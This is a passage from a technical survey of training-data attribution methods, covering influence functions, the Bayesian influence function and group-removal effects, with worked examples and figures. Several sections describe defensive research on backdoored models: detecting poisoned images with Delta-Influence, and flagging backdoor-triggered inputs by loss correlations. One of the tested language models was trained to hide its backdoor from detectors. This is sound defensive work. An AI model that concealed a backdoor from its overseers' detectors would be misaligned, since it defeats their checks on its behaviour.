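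This extends the evidence to a larger dataset and to fresh retraining, but the task was to explain a picture, not to correct errors. It also gives little support to the claim that EWC-influence is better because of full optimisation. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues found that a few Newton updates were enough, in some cases just one, and a single update moves the parameters in the same direction as an influence function would. The remaining difference is that the method measures the actual change in each training image's loss, whereas an influence function extrapolates that change from a slope. They also got better results by updating only the layers that connect the text to the image, a small part of the network.

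No study seems to have directly compared EWC-influence with EK-FAC or the Bayesian influence function by late 2026. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation on language models, compares three gradient-based methods but no counterfactual-posterior method. Tanno and colleagues' 2022 experiments included LiSSA but not EK-FAC. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA, so its omission may matter more for speed than for accuracy. ASTRA and MAGIC would be harder to beat because both predict the results of retraining much better than EK-FAC.

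The backdoor experiments by Li and colleagues would make a suitable test of EWC-influence, which was not among the methods they compared. They poisoned 1% or less of the training images in most settings and gave each method a single misclassified test image. EK-FAC found only a few of the poisoned images, with low precision. Their own method, Delta-Influence, improves on EK-FAC by recomputing the influence scores after giving the test image a random label and blurring, rotating or recolouring it. The scores of poisoned images drop consistently after these changes, while those of clean images show no clear trend, so the method flags images whose scores drop after nearly all of the changes. Delta-Influence removed the attacks more successfully than any other method they compared.

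## What is gained by sampling many parameter settings?

EWC-influence compares two models, one that has learned the failures and one that has not. The *Bayesian influence function* (BIF) uses hundreds or thousands of models, sampling parameter settings that are plausible given the training data. For each setting, it records the loss on every training example and on the failure set. It then calculates harm scores from these losses without an inverse Hessian. A training example gets a positive score if the settings that fit it well tend to have high loss on the failure set.

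### From a derivative to a covariance

Give one training example $z$ a weight $w$, so that its likelihood enters the posterior raised to the power $w$:

$$p_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(w)}\; p(\theta \mid D\setminus z)\; p(z\mid\theta)^w.$$

At $w=1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and at $w=0$ it is the counterfactual posterior without $z$. The constant $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

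$$\frac{d \log p_w(\theta)}{dw} = \log p(z\mid\theta) - \mathbb{E}_w[\log p(z\mid\theta)],$$

because the derivative of $\log Z(w)$ is the average log-likelihood of $z$. As the weight of $z$ rises, a parameter setting gains probability if it fits $z$ better than average. The expected loss on the failure set therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w[L(F,\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_w\Big[L(F,\theta)\,\big(\log p(z\mid\theta) - \mathbb{E}_w[\log p(z\mid\theta)]\big)\Big] = -\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(L(F,\theta),\, L(z,\theta)\big).$$

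The BIF is this rate at $w=1$. It is positive when giving $z$ more weight would raise the failure loss, so it can serve as a harm score without a sign change.

Statisticians used the identity long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (Iba, 2023) cites work on it from as early as 1996. *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (Giordano and Broderick, 2023) examines how much a Bayesian estimate would vary if the data had been a different random sample. One of its examples is a forecast of the 2016 US presidential election, which might have been different if the pollsters had called other people. The paper shows that the covariances from a single set of posterior samples can replace refitting the model to many resampled datasets, because they measure how strongly the estimate depends on each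 observation. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) uses the same covariances for a similar purpose.

The BIF is still a slope, so using it to predict the effect of full removal means extrapolating from $w=1$ to $w=0$. Both Iba and Giordano and Broderick also give the second derivative, the posterior average of

$$\big(L(F,\theta)-\mathbb{E}[L(F,\theta)]\big)\,\big(L(z,\theta)-\mathbb{E}[L(z,\theta)]\big)^2,$$

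which the same samples can estimate. Subtracting half of it from the BIF gives a second-order harm score. In the model of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a test value of 2 as the failure, the scores are:

| Value removed | BIF | With second-order term | True fall in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.97 | +2.59 | +1.96 |
| 3 | −0.53 | −0.70 | −0.76 |
| 2 | −1.03 | −1.41 | −1.60 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −2.20 | −2.54 |

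The BIF is within 0.03 of the ordinary influence function for all four values, so averaging over the posterior barely improved the estimate. Most of the error comes from extrapolation, and the second-order term removes between a third and 70% of it.

### The link to the counterfactual posterior

The first-order harm score of Tanno and colleagues is the fall in an example's average log-likelihood once the model has learned the failures. To connect it to the BIF, let the model learn the failures gradually. Weight the posterior by $p(F\mid\theta)^t$ and raise $t$ from 0 to 1. The argument above, with $F$ in place of $z$, shows that the average log-likelihood of $z$ changes at a rate equal to its covariance with $\log p(F\mid\theta)$. Adding up these changes gives the whole score:

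$$\hat r(z) = -\int_0^1 \mathrm{Cov}_t\big(\log p(z\mid\theta),\, \log p(F\mid\theta)\big)\,dt.$$

The quantity being added up along the path is the BIF at $t=0$, before the model has learned anything from the failures. For the value 10, this quantity falls from 2.97 at $t=0$ to 2.03 at $t=1$, and its average over the path is the first-order score of 2.46.

The choice between the two scores matters more for a large failure set. With forty test values of 2, retraining without the training value 10 lowers the total failure loss by 80. The first-order score for the 10 is only 12.5. The BIF is 119, because it is a covariance with the total failure loss and so grows in proportion to the number of failures.

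The BIF also gives the correct sign to the helpful value 3.5 in the example with training values 1, 2, 3.5 and 9.5, where EWC-influence reversed it. The BIF score for 3.5 is −11.25. For a large failure set, I would trust the BIF's sign over the sign of a score computed by first training the model on all the failures.

### Singular models

In a *regular* model, different parameter settings make different predictions, and the Fisher information matrix has an inverse. With enough data, the posterior becomes a narrow bell curve around the best setting, and the BIF approaches the ordinary influence function. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that realistic models are instead *singular*, meaning the Fisher matrix has no inverse at some settings, and a curve or surface of settings can compute the same function.

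For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by $\theta_1\theta_2$, and the data are best fit by a product of 4. Every point on the curve $\theta_1\theta_2=4$, such as $(1,4)$, $(2,2)$ or $(4,1)$, fits equally well. The loss doesn't change along the curve, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue there and no inverse. More data would not help, because every point on the curve would fit the new data equally well.

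Deep networks have many such directions. For instance, scaling up the weights going into a unit and scaling down those coming out often leaves the output unchanged. The influence function is then undefined without damping or a pseudoinverse. A covariance doesn't need either fix, because moving along the curve changes neither the training example's loss nor the failure loss, and so adds nothing to their covariance.

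Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how the posterior of such a model behaves as data accumulate. According to *Math for AI safety*, it is still an open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. This uncertainty also applies to the BIF, because it describes a posterior, while the network being debugged was trained by gradient descent.

### Sampling around one trained network

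No one can sample the full posterior of a large network, and someone debugging a particular network may not want samples from far away. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, therefore defined a *local* BIF, which replaces the prior with a pull towards the trained parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$p_\gamma(\theta) \;\propto\; \exp\Big\{-\beta\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta) \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

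Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull, and $\beta$ sets how much the training data count. The method draws samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

1. Start at $\hat\theta$.
2. Run the network on the training examples and the failures, and record their losses.
3. Compute the gradient of the training loss on a small random batch, scaled up to represent all the data, and add the pull $\gamma(\theta-\hat\theta)$.
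4. Move against this total by a step of $\epsilon/2$, and add random noise of variance $\epsilon$ to every parameter.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually in several independent chains, and compute the covariance between the recorded losses.

For a failure set, step 2 can store just the total failure loss at each draw. The backward pass in step 3 covers only a small batch, so the method never needs a separate gradient for each training example.

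The sampler's noise makes it unnecessary to invert the Hessian. In a steep direction, the gradient quickly pushes the parameters back toward $\hat\theta$, while in a flat direction they move much further away. Once the sampler settles, the variance along a direction is approximately one over the curvature, which is the factor that inverting the Hessian would supply. Kreer and colleagues show that when the posterior is roughly Gaussian, the leading term of the local BIF is the damped influence function. The damping, measured against the average training loss, is $\lambda = \gamma/(n\beta)$.

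Flat directions are still a problem, because the sampler explores them slowly. In plain Langevin sampling, a direction whose average-loss curvature is $a$ takes about $2/[\epsilon(n\beta a+\gamma)]$ steps to settle. Kreer and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.00001$, $n\beta = 200$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$ on CIFAR-10, so even the flattest directions settle in about 20 steps. Without the pull from $\gamma$, a direction with a curvature of 0.0001 would take about ten million steps.

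This speed comes with heavy damping. These settings correspond to $\lambda = 50$, whereas Koh and Liang used 0.01. Directions with curvature well below 50 all get nearly the same weight, so across most of the parameter space the main term of the score is close to a plain dot product of gradients. In practice, the local BIF may therefore use much less information about the loss's curvature than its derivation suggests.

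### When spread makes an example look helpful

The BIF differs from the influence function because it measures the loss averaged over a spread of parameter settings. For a bell-shaped posterior, the first two terms are

$$\mathrm{BIF}(z) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, g_F^\top H^{-1} g_z \;-\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H_F H^{-1} H_z H^{-1}\big),$$

where $g_F$, $g_z$, $H_F$ and $H_z$ are the gradients and Hessians of the failure loss and of $z$'s loss. The first term is the ordinary harm score. The second, for convex losses, can only lower the score. Every training example helps to pin down the parameters, and a tighter posterior usually means a lower average loss.

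In the four-number model, this second term is only −0.03. It matters more in the two-parameter model, where example B's wrong target causes the error but the first term is zero. With a noise variance of 1 and a flat prior, the second term is −0.5, so the BIF scores B as helpful. That score is correct for the average loss, because without B almost nothing would constrain $\theta_1$ and the posterior would spread without limit. But retraining from scratch without B corrects the error, and EWC-influence, which ignores the spread, gave B a positive score.

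A similar effect may explain a difference between the BIF and EK-FAC that Kreer and colleagues noticed in Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The two methods often picked the same images as most helpful, such as other terriers for a test image of a terrier, but the BIF found few strongly harmful images. Its scores for the most harmful images were typically about a tenth the size of its scores for the most helpful, whereas EK-FAC's were often similar in size. The methods also sometimes disagreed on whether an image was helpful or harmful. For a test image of a lemon, EK-FAC scored training images of oranges as harmful, while the BIF scored them as helpful.

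Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right. Training on oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another, and the sampling settings may have picked up the coarser effect. Whatever the reason, this weakness is serious for debugging, where the goal is to find the harmful examples.

These methods also often divide the covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses, which gives a correlation between −1 and 1. This stops a few examples with highly variable losses from dominating the ranking, but it also removes the size of the effect. In the four-number model, the normalised scores for 10, 3, 2 and 1 are +0.97, −0.99, −1.00 and −1.00, so 3 looks about as helpful as 1, although removing 1 does more than three times as much damage. Mislabelled examples often have highly variable losses, so the unnormalised score seems better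 for finding them.

### Tests against retraining

Kreer and colleagues ran their main test on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, a network with about two million parameters. They retrained it 100 times on random subsets of the training images, used all 10,000 test images as queries, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The BIF's linear datamodelling score (LDS) matched EK-FAC's, and both beat plain gradient products and TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients. The BIF did slightly better than EK-FAC when there were fewer training images to score and slightly worse when there were more. EK-FAC was about five times faster.

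The scores varied a lot between seeds, but those of the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient products rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. Noise between training runs is another likely cause. All the BIF's samples lie close to one trained network, so they don't show what a network from another training run would do. In this test, the network being scored had also trained for eight passes through the data, while the retrained ones had trained for only one.

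The paper's formula for the LDS is also unusual because it compares test images on the same retrained model, rather than retrained models on the same test image. A method could score well on this version partly by recognising difficult images. This doesn't favour the BIF over EK-FAC in any obvious way, but it makes the results hard to compare with LDS scores in other papers.

On language models the results were worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, on Wikipedia text and retrained it on 100 random halves of the 4,096 training passages:

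| Method | Average LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient products | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF's 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampling settings. Someone debugging a model would not have 100 retrained copies for choosing the settings, so they should expect to do worse. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close it.

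### A hundred times faster, for a few queries

The BIF's clearest advantage is its speed on large models. Kreer and colleagues compared it with EK-FAC on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, scoring 400 training passages for 18 queries. On the largest models, the BIF was about a hundred times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. Checking the scores' accuracy would have required retraining the models, which takes too much compute at this size, so the comparison covers only speed and memory use.

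Most of EK-FAC's time went into fitting its approximation of the Hessian on a million passages of text. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the stored result was 41 gigabytes. The fit is needed only once, so the gap would shrink with more queries. Kreer and colleagues also ran EK-FAC in a mode that saves memory by moving some work to slower processors, which may have widened the gap.

The number of training examples matters even more for finding the causes of a failure. The BIF has to run the network on every candidate example at every draw, which meant 2,000 runs per passage in this test. With a single failure set, EK-FAC needs only one gradient per passage once it has been fitted. Even if a gradient takes ten times as long as a run, the BIF takes about 200 times as long to score each passage. That hardly matters for 400 passages, but it rules out searching a whole training corpus. A sensible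 approach would be to pick out a few hundred candidates with a faster method and then score those with the BIF.

The BIF can also score individual tokens without extra computation, because a language model's loss is a sum over tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, losses varied together for tokens such as translations ("She" and "elle"), numbers and their spellings ("3" and "three"), and near-synonyms. These pairs show that the scores reflect meaning, but not that one token caused the model to predict another.

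### Settings without a theory

The BIF's sampler can introduce both noise and bias. With 400 independent draws, the number used in the CIFAR-10 test, two unrelated losses typically have a chance correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. Among 47,500 unrelated training images, the largest chance correlation would be about 0.2. The real noise is greater because successive draws lie close together and so aren't independent. More draws reduce this noise, but not the bias of a sampler that never reaches the right distribution.

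Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that singular models probably violate the assumptions used in existing proofs that such samplers converge on the whole posterior. They propose instead judging samplers by how well they capture the region around one solution. Of the common algorithms they tested, the best was a version of Langevin sampling that adapts its step size to each parameter, as the RMSProp optimiser does. It recovered useful local information in models with up to about 100 million parameters, far fewer than the largest models in the speed test.

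The second kind of error comes from $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which help define the local posterior. Changing them changes the quantity being estimated, and there is not yet a theory for choosing the values that correspond to removing an example and retraining. Across their experiments, Kreer and colleagues used values of $n\beta$ from 10 to 2,000 and of $\gamma$ from 300 to 50,000. The LDS was sensitive to these settings on Pythia-14M, but on CIFAR-10 it was stable over a wide range of them, provided that the sampler discarded its first 100 steps and the recorded losses had levelled off. More computation cannot reduce EK-FAC's error, so the BIF has more room to improve, but at present it is harder to use reliably.

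### The Memory-Perturbation Equation

Nickl and colleagues use a Bayesian method that needs little or no sampling. Their *Memory-Perturbation Equation* also starts by dividing the posterior by the likelihood of the removed data. For a bell curve and similar distributions, this division becomes a subtraction. In the four-number model, two numbers describe the posterior: its precision (one over the variance), which is 4, and the precision times the mean, which is 16. The value 10 contributed 1 to the precision and 10 to the product. Subtracting these leaves 3 and 6, so the new mean is $6/3=2$, which is exactly right.

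A neural network's likelihoods don't have such a convenient form, so the equation replaces each example's contribution with its natural gradient. For a bell-curve posterior, the resulting estimate of how much an example's removal would change the model's prediction on that same example has two factors:

$$\text{change in prediction} \;\approx\; \text{prediction error} \times \text{prediction variance}.$$

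The model is therefore most sensitive to examples that it gets wrong and is unsure about. For the value 10, the error is −6 and the variance is 0.25, and their product is the familiar estimate of −1.5. Nickl and colleagues compared such estimates with the effects of actually removing examples from three image datasets, and the estimates ranked the changes in roughly the right order. A small fraction of the images accounted for most of the large changes, and these images often looked mislabelled or ambiguous.

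Unlike the ordinary influence function, the equation also applies before training has finished. Many optimisers already maintain a rough estimate of the curvature, and the equation uses that estimate in place of the Hessian. The sensitivities closely tracked the test loss throughout training when the optimiser was designed to approximate a posterior, but less closely with ordinary SGD and a separately computed K-FAC approximation.

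None of these tests used a failure set. To apply the equation to one, we can multiply an example's estimated effect on the parameters by the gradient of the failure loss, which gives something very close to an influence function. The equation adds a principled choice of curvature matrix for each optimiser. That could matter, since Deng and colleagues found that assuming the wrong optimiser greatly reduces accuracy.

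### Influence that changes during training

The BIF doesn't require the model to be at a minimum of the loss, so one can compute it at any training checkpoint. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used it in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* to show that the same example can help at one stage of training and harm at another.

Their explanation starts from a posterior divided between two kinds of solution, $U$ and $V$, as happens when a model is switching from one way of solving a task to another. The covariance of two losses then has two parts. One is the average covariance within each kind of solution. The other is

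$$\pi_U\,\pi_V\,\big(\mu_{z,U}-\mu_{z,V}\big)\big(\mu_{F,U}-\mu_{F,V}\big),$$

where $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ are the probabilities of the two kinds, and each $\mu$ is an average loss. Suppose that the average loss on a training example is 1 under $U$ and 3 under $V$, while the failure loss is 4 under $U$ and 1 under $V$. When the two kinds are equally probable, this part is $0.25\times(-2)\times 3 = -1.5$, which adds 1.5 to the harm score. When one kind has a probability of 95%, it adds less than 0.3. The scores should therefore peak during a transition, especially for examples on which the two solutions disagree.

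Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Training on "dog" at first helps the network predict the features of "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, while the network learns to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" worsens its predictions for "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" and comparing the losses throughout training showed the same pattern. Leaving an example out only around the time its BIF peaked also had a larger effect than leaving it out at other times.

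In Pythia models, the scores among tokens that repeat a pattern from earlier in the same text began to change after about 128 training steps and peaked at about 30,000. Earlier research had found that the models develop the mechanism for continuing such patterns, and later partly lose it, at around the same times. In a small language model, this mechanism developed much faster when repeated patterns were given more weight just as it began to form than when they were given more weight earlier.

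Lee and colleagues warn that methods that add up an example's effects over the whole training run can hide effects that cancel out. This is a drawback for understanding how a model learns, but we want the total when deciding which examples to remove, because removing an example removes both its early help and its later harm. Scores for each stage of training are more useful for deciding when to show an example to the model.

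The same sampled settings can also score a proposed correction to an example. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote responses in fine-tuning data to teach language models to decline unanswerable questions. They used the BIF to compare the original and rewritten responses at each saved stage of training, and the rewritten ones consistently scored as more helpful. Someone who suspects that an example is mislabeled could score it with its current label and the proposed one before deciding whether to retrain.

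### Flagging unusual behaviour

The covariance can be computed for any two examples, even if neither comes from the training data. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used this to detect inputs that a model handles abnormally, even when its answer looks normal. They start with a small set of trusted examples and sample parameter settings around the trained model. For each new input, they correlate the loss on the model's own prediction with the losses on the trusted examples across these settings. A low correlation suggests that the model is relying on something it doesn't use for the trusted examples.

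The main tests of the method used inputs with backdoor triggers. A backdoor has to leave the model's ordinary predictions intact, so it should depend on parameter directions in which the loss on trusted examples barely curves. Random parameter changes in those directions affect the backdoor much more than the trusted examples, which keeps the correlation between the two low.

Across 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, with 5% of the training images poisoned, the method's average rating was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. With only 0.1% of the images poisoned, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The method was more successful with language models, where it rated a randomly chosen backdoored input as more suspicious than a normal one at least 98% of the time. This held even for a model trained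 to hide its backdoor from detectors that examine internal activations.

The method takes more computation than those detectors, and it needs examples that the model is known to process normally. It also identifies suspicious inputs without tracing them to training data. But it could help earlier in debugging, when someone needs to divide a mixed collection of errors into sets that each share a cause. In a language model with two backdoors, the correlations separated inputs with one trigger from those with the other, and both from normal inputs. Ordinary errors may not separate as cleanly, because they don't necessarily depend on such distinct mechanisms.

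## Do scores for single examples predict what happens when many are removed?

The influence function and the first-order posterior score both score a group of training examples by adding up its members' scores. For the influence function, this works because the gradient of a group's loss is the sum of its members' gradients, and the same inverse Hessian multiplies each of them. Additivity makes ranking practical, because sorting examples by score replaces a search through groups. But the true effect of removing a group and retraining may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each example alone.

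### Two copies of one mistake

Suppose a model predicts $\theta x$, and the only training examples with a certain feature are two copies of the same mislabeled example. Each has an input of 1 and a target of 10 that should be 0. The loss is half the squared error, summed over the examples, and a weak penalty of $0.05\,\theta^2$ pulls $\theta$ towards zero. Training gives $\theta = 20/2.1 = 9.52$, so a test input of 1 with the correct answer 0 has a loss of 45.4.

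Removing one copy barely helps, because the other still holds $\theta$ at 9.09. Removing both lets $\theta$ fall to 0, which corrects the error completely. These are the harm scores, with the penalty treated as a prior and a noise variance of 1 for the posterior score:

| Score | One copy, estimated | One copy, exact | Both copies, sum of estimates | Both copies, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function (fall in failure loss) | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 45.4 |
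| First-order posterior score (rise in log-probability) | 6.1 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 29.7 |

Better estimates for single examples would not solve the problem. Even the exact effects of removing each copy alone add up to only 8.1, less than a fifth of the effect of removing both.

### Why the rankings often survive

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to make the summed scores as inaccurate as possible. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. In some groups the examples shared a feature value or a class, in some they had similar inputs or gradients, and in others they all strongly helped or all strongly harmed one test prediction. They also included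 random groups for comparison.

The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often badly wrong. Most were too small, and Koh and colleagues suggest that influence could serve as an approximate lower bound on the true effect.

That suggestion doesn't extend to harmful groups because, for test loss, the consistent underestimation held only for groups whose removal made the loss rise. For a harmful group, the errors in the parameters and in the loss push the estimate in opposite directions, as they did for the value 10 in the four-number model. Someone repairing a failure set therefore can't assume the true improvement will be at least as large as predicted.

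Their explanation for the underestimation uses the Newton step, which accounts for the change in curvature and closely matched retraining on most of their datasets. For $c$ copies of one example with leverage $h$, it moves a linear model's prediction by

$$\text{Newton step} = \frac{\text{influence estimate}}{1-ch}.$$

In the two-copy example, $h = 1/2.1 = 0.476$, so the true movement of $\theta$ is 21 times the estimate. This multiplier is large when few of the remaining examples constrain the model in the same direction as the removed ones. If it were similar for every group, the estimates would still rank the groups correctly, even though their sizes were wrong.

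Scores for single examples are not guaranteed to predict the effect of removing many. Koh and colleagues built synthetic datasets in which the multiplier varied so much between groups that the correlation was low, and others in which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs. They could not explain why real datasets behave so much better than the theory guarantees, and they left neural networks as an open question.

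They also tested groups that arise naturally. In a dataset of sentences about chemicals and diseases, simple rules had supplied the labels, and each group contained the examples labelled by one rule. A rule's influence depended on how many examples it labelled, but not on how often it was right. This is partly because each rule gave only positive or only negative labels, so removing a widely used rule shifted the class balance, which improved predictions for one class and worsened them for the other. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, workers whose examples improved predictions for some genres of text worsened them for others. A large harm score for a source is therefore weak evidence that its data are faulty.

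### Corrections to the sum

The simplest correction keeps the scores additive. *Rescaled Influence Functions* gives each example its own Newton step, which for logistic regression means dividing its influence by $1-h$. Across five classification datasets, with 0.1% to 5% of the examples removed, the rescaled sums were close to the effects measured by retraining, while the ordinary sums usually underestimated them. The improvement was greatest when the model had about as many features as examples, or more. The method was also much more accurate at estimating the effect of removing a mislabelled copy of a test image from the training set.

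Rescaling corrects for each example's own leverage but not for the overlap between examples. The accuracy guarantee assumes that different examples mostly affect different directions in parameter space, and duplicates violate that assumption. In the two-copy example, the rescaled sum gives a change in $\theta$ of 0.87, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary sum and 9.52 for retraining.

A Newton step for the whole group also accounts for the overlap. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* proves how much this can help in logistic regression with randomly generated features. If the model has $d$ parameters and $k$ examples are removed at random, the influence function's error is about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the Newton step's, ignoring logarithmic terms, or about ten times for 10,000 parameters and 100 removals. This holds when $d$ is much larger than $k$ and both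 are small relative to the square root of the dataset's size.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a term for the interactions between group members, which takes only one extra Hessian-vector product. For duplicates in a linear model, the reason it helps is visible in the series

$$\frac{1}{1-ch} = 1 + ch + (ch)^2 + \dots$$

The ordinary influence function keeps only the 1, and a second-order estimate keeps $1+ch$. The second-order estimate works well when $ch$ is small. In the two-copy example, $ch$ is 0.95, so the second-order multiplier is 1.95, but the correct multiplier is 21.

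Basu, You and Feizi tested their estimate with logistic regression on a misclassified test digit. When they removed random groups containing more than 36% of the training images, their estimate's correlation with the results of retraining was almost always at least 40% higher than the first-order estimate's. For groups drawn from a single class, it was at least 15% higher, even when the groups were fairly small. In a neural network with two hidden layers, neither estimate correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

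The second-order estimate corrects the movement of the parameters. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects for the curvature of the failure loss. If $\delta$ is the estimated movement of the parameters when the group is removed, the method adds $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H_F\,\delta$ to the predicted change in loss, where $H_F$ is the Hessian of the failure loss. This term is a sum of contributions from every pair of examples in the group. For logistic regression, the paper proves that similar examples are redundant when they have the same label, but complement each other when their labels differ, because together they locate the decision boundary.

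They removed groups of similar examples and retrained models from scratch on six combinations of dataset and model, up to a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. Their estimate had the highest rank correlation in all six, exceeding the ordinary sum's by up to 0.67. Adding the term from Basu, You and Feizi either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

These tests measured average loss on held-out data, where many groups are helpful. For a helpful group, the curvature term moves the estimate toward the true change. In the model of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing 1 and 2 raises the failure loss by 8.13, and the correction raises the estimate from 2.5 to 3.28. When the two copies of a mistake are removed, the correction lowers the predicted improvement from 4.3 to 4.2, although the true improvement is 45.4. The curvature term accounts for the flattening of the loss but not for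 the much larger movement of the parameters, so its results on held-out data may not carry over to harmful groups.

*Groups Don't Move as One* addresses the case where a group's total is small because large effects within it cancel. Its method clusters the members by their effects on the parameters, then gives each cluster a weight that accounts for the curvature of the removed data. The variance of the members' scores tended to be higher where the ordinary sum was less accurate, so a high variance could serve as a warning. But duplicates have identical scores, so their variance is zero and would give no warning. The reweighting would still recover the full movement of $\theta$ for the two copies.

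### Why the top of the list may not be the worst group

Even when every example's score is exact, the $K$ highest-scoring examples are not always the group of $K$ whose removal has the largest effect. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear regression, where the effect of any removal has an exact formula. The paper distinguishes two ways in which a group's effect can differ from the sum of its members' individual effects.

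*Amplification* is what happens with duplicates. The effect of removing all $c$ copies of an example, divided by the effect of removing one, is

$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch},$$

which grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. In one of their counterexamples, two points far from the test prediction's line have the largest individual effects, but a pair of near-identical points with high leverage forms the most influential pair. The same would happen if the two-copy example were part of a larger model in which two unrelated examples each lowered the failure loss by 5. Someone allowed to delete two examples would choose those and gain 10, when deleting the two copies would gain 45.4.

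*Cancellation* is the opposite problem, in which removing two individually harmful examples does less good than removing one. On a failure set, this can also happen because the removals push the model's prediction past the right answer. Suppose the training values are 0, 0, 6 and 6, the model predicts their mean, and the correct answer for the failure is 2. The mean is 3, so the loss (half the squared error) is 0.5. Removing either 6 brings the mean to exactly 2, but removing both brings it to 0 and raises the loss to 2. The influence function gives each 6 a harm score of 0.75, so it predicts that removing both will lower the loss by 1.5, when the loss actually rises by 1.5.

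Hu and colleagues study an alternative, an *adaptive greedy* algorithm that removes the highest-scoring example, refits the model, recomputes all the scores and repeats. In the example above, every score is zero after the first 6 is removed, so the algorithm stops at the right point. They prove that, for linear regression under particular assumptions, the algorithm finds the most influential pair when cancellation makes the ordinary ranking fail, if the top-ranked example belongs to that pair.

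They compared the two algorithms on a linear regression for concrete strength, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms and a small neural network on MNIST. On average, the adaptive version selected groups with more influence at every group size, but it needs a new model after each removal. Their MNIST experiment averaged five networks to reduce noise, so choosing 50 examples by full retraining would have taken about 250 training runs. They used approximations instead.

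An adaptive algorithm also doesn't solve amplification. If neither copy of a mistake ranks first, the algorithm starts with some other example and cannot go back. Basu, You and Feizi instead search for the whole group at once, using a relaxed form of the problem to maximise their second-order estimate of its influence. On synthetic data, this found groups with higher estimated influence than the ordinary ranking did, but they judged the groups by the same estimate they had maximised. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) looks for failures of additive rankings in natural data, where removing a surprisingly small fraction of the examples can change a conclusion.

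The linear datamodelling score (LDS) does little to expose these errors, because removing a random 1% of the training data removes both copies of a given pair only about once in 10,000 subsets. Hu and colleagues also object that the score assumes additivity, so a method may do well because it shares the assumption. This concern applies to *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026), which learns small adjustments to a language model's internal activations that imitate training on different subsets, and penalises adjustments whose effects aren't additive across examples. It achieves the highest LDS in the paper's comparison on pretraining data, but the score doesn't reveal whether the penalty hides real interactions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) instead models redundancy and complementarity directly, which gave the lowest error in its tests of joint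 removals.

### Scoring a group by the information lost

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, define a score for groups from the start. For a group $S$ and a test input $x_*$, the *information loss* is the rise in the entropy of the model's output when $S$ is absent. If the output has a bell-shaped distribution, this is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_* \mid D\setminus S)}{\mathrm{Var}(f_* \mid D)},$$

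where $f_*$ is the output for $x_*$. In the two-copy example, removing one copy gives a score of 0.32 and removing both gives 1.52, more than twice as much. The score therefore recognises that each copy makes up for the absence of the other.

The Gaussian process that stands in for the network is a distribution over functions in which similar inputs have similar outputs. The similarity of two inputs is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at those inputs. Random projection compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers to save memory, and treating classification as regression gives the variance an exact formula.

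Finding the group with the greatest information loss is still intractable, and building the group greedily, one example at a time, isn't guaranteed to come close. The paper therefore also proposes *information gain*, the fall in uncertainty from training on $S$ alone. Each example adds less to this score than it would to a smaller group, so greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible score.

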